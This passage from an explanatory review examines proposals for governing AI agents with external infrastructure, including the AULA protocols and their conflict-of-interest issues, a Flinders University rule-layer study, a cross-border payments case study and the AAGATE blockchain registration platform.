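Blycha and colleagues argue that AI companies should not own the infrastructure that governs their agents, because of the conflict of interest. Yet a company, Nooriam, developed and currently manages AULA's two open protocols, and they invite governments and businesses to discuss implementation in commercial confidence. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could later take over the protocols. They would also make the operators who hold companies' legal records answer to a court or regulator. Both safeguards would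 need to be in place before companies came to depend on the system.

### What people have built and tested

Researchers are running simulations of AULA on a supercomputer to compare it with existing controls, but they have not published results. The protocol that agents would use to show their authority to other companies also does not yet have a detailed specification.

Blycha and colleagues describe the nearest evidence, which comes from a simpler system at Flinders University in Australia. Researchers put a layer of fixed rules around four AI models that answered questions about government services. Over about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. This supports keeping rules outside the model, but the models only gave advice, and the researchers limited their recommendations to that use. The models did not spend money or deal with other agents.

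Ruan illustrates the separation of powers with a case study of cross-border payments that describes a design, not the results of a trial. The NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, is developing the technology, and its token would be used for deposits and penalties, so an independent test would be especially useful.

Parts of ETHOS have appeared in software designs. *AAGATE* (2025) describes an agent-governance platform that can copy each agent's registration to a public blockchain, along with the agent's risk class and a fingerprint of its compliance record. The copying is optional, so companies that run a pilot on their own can skip it.
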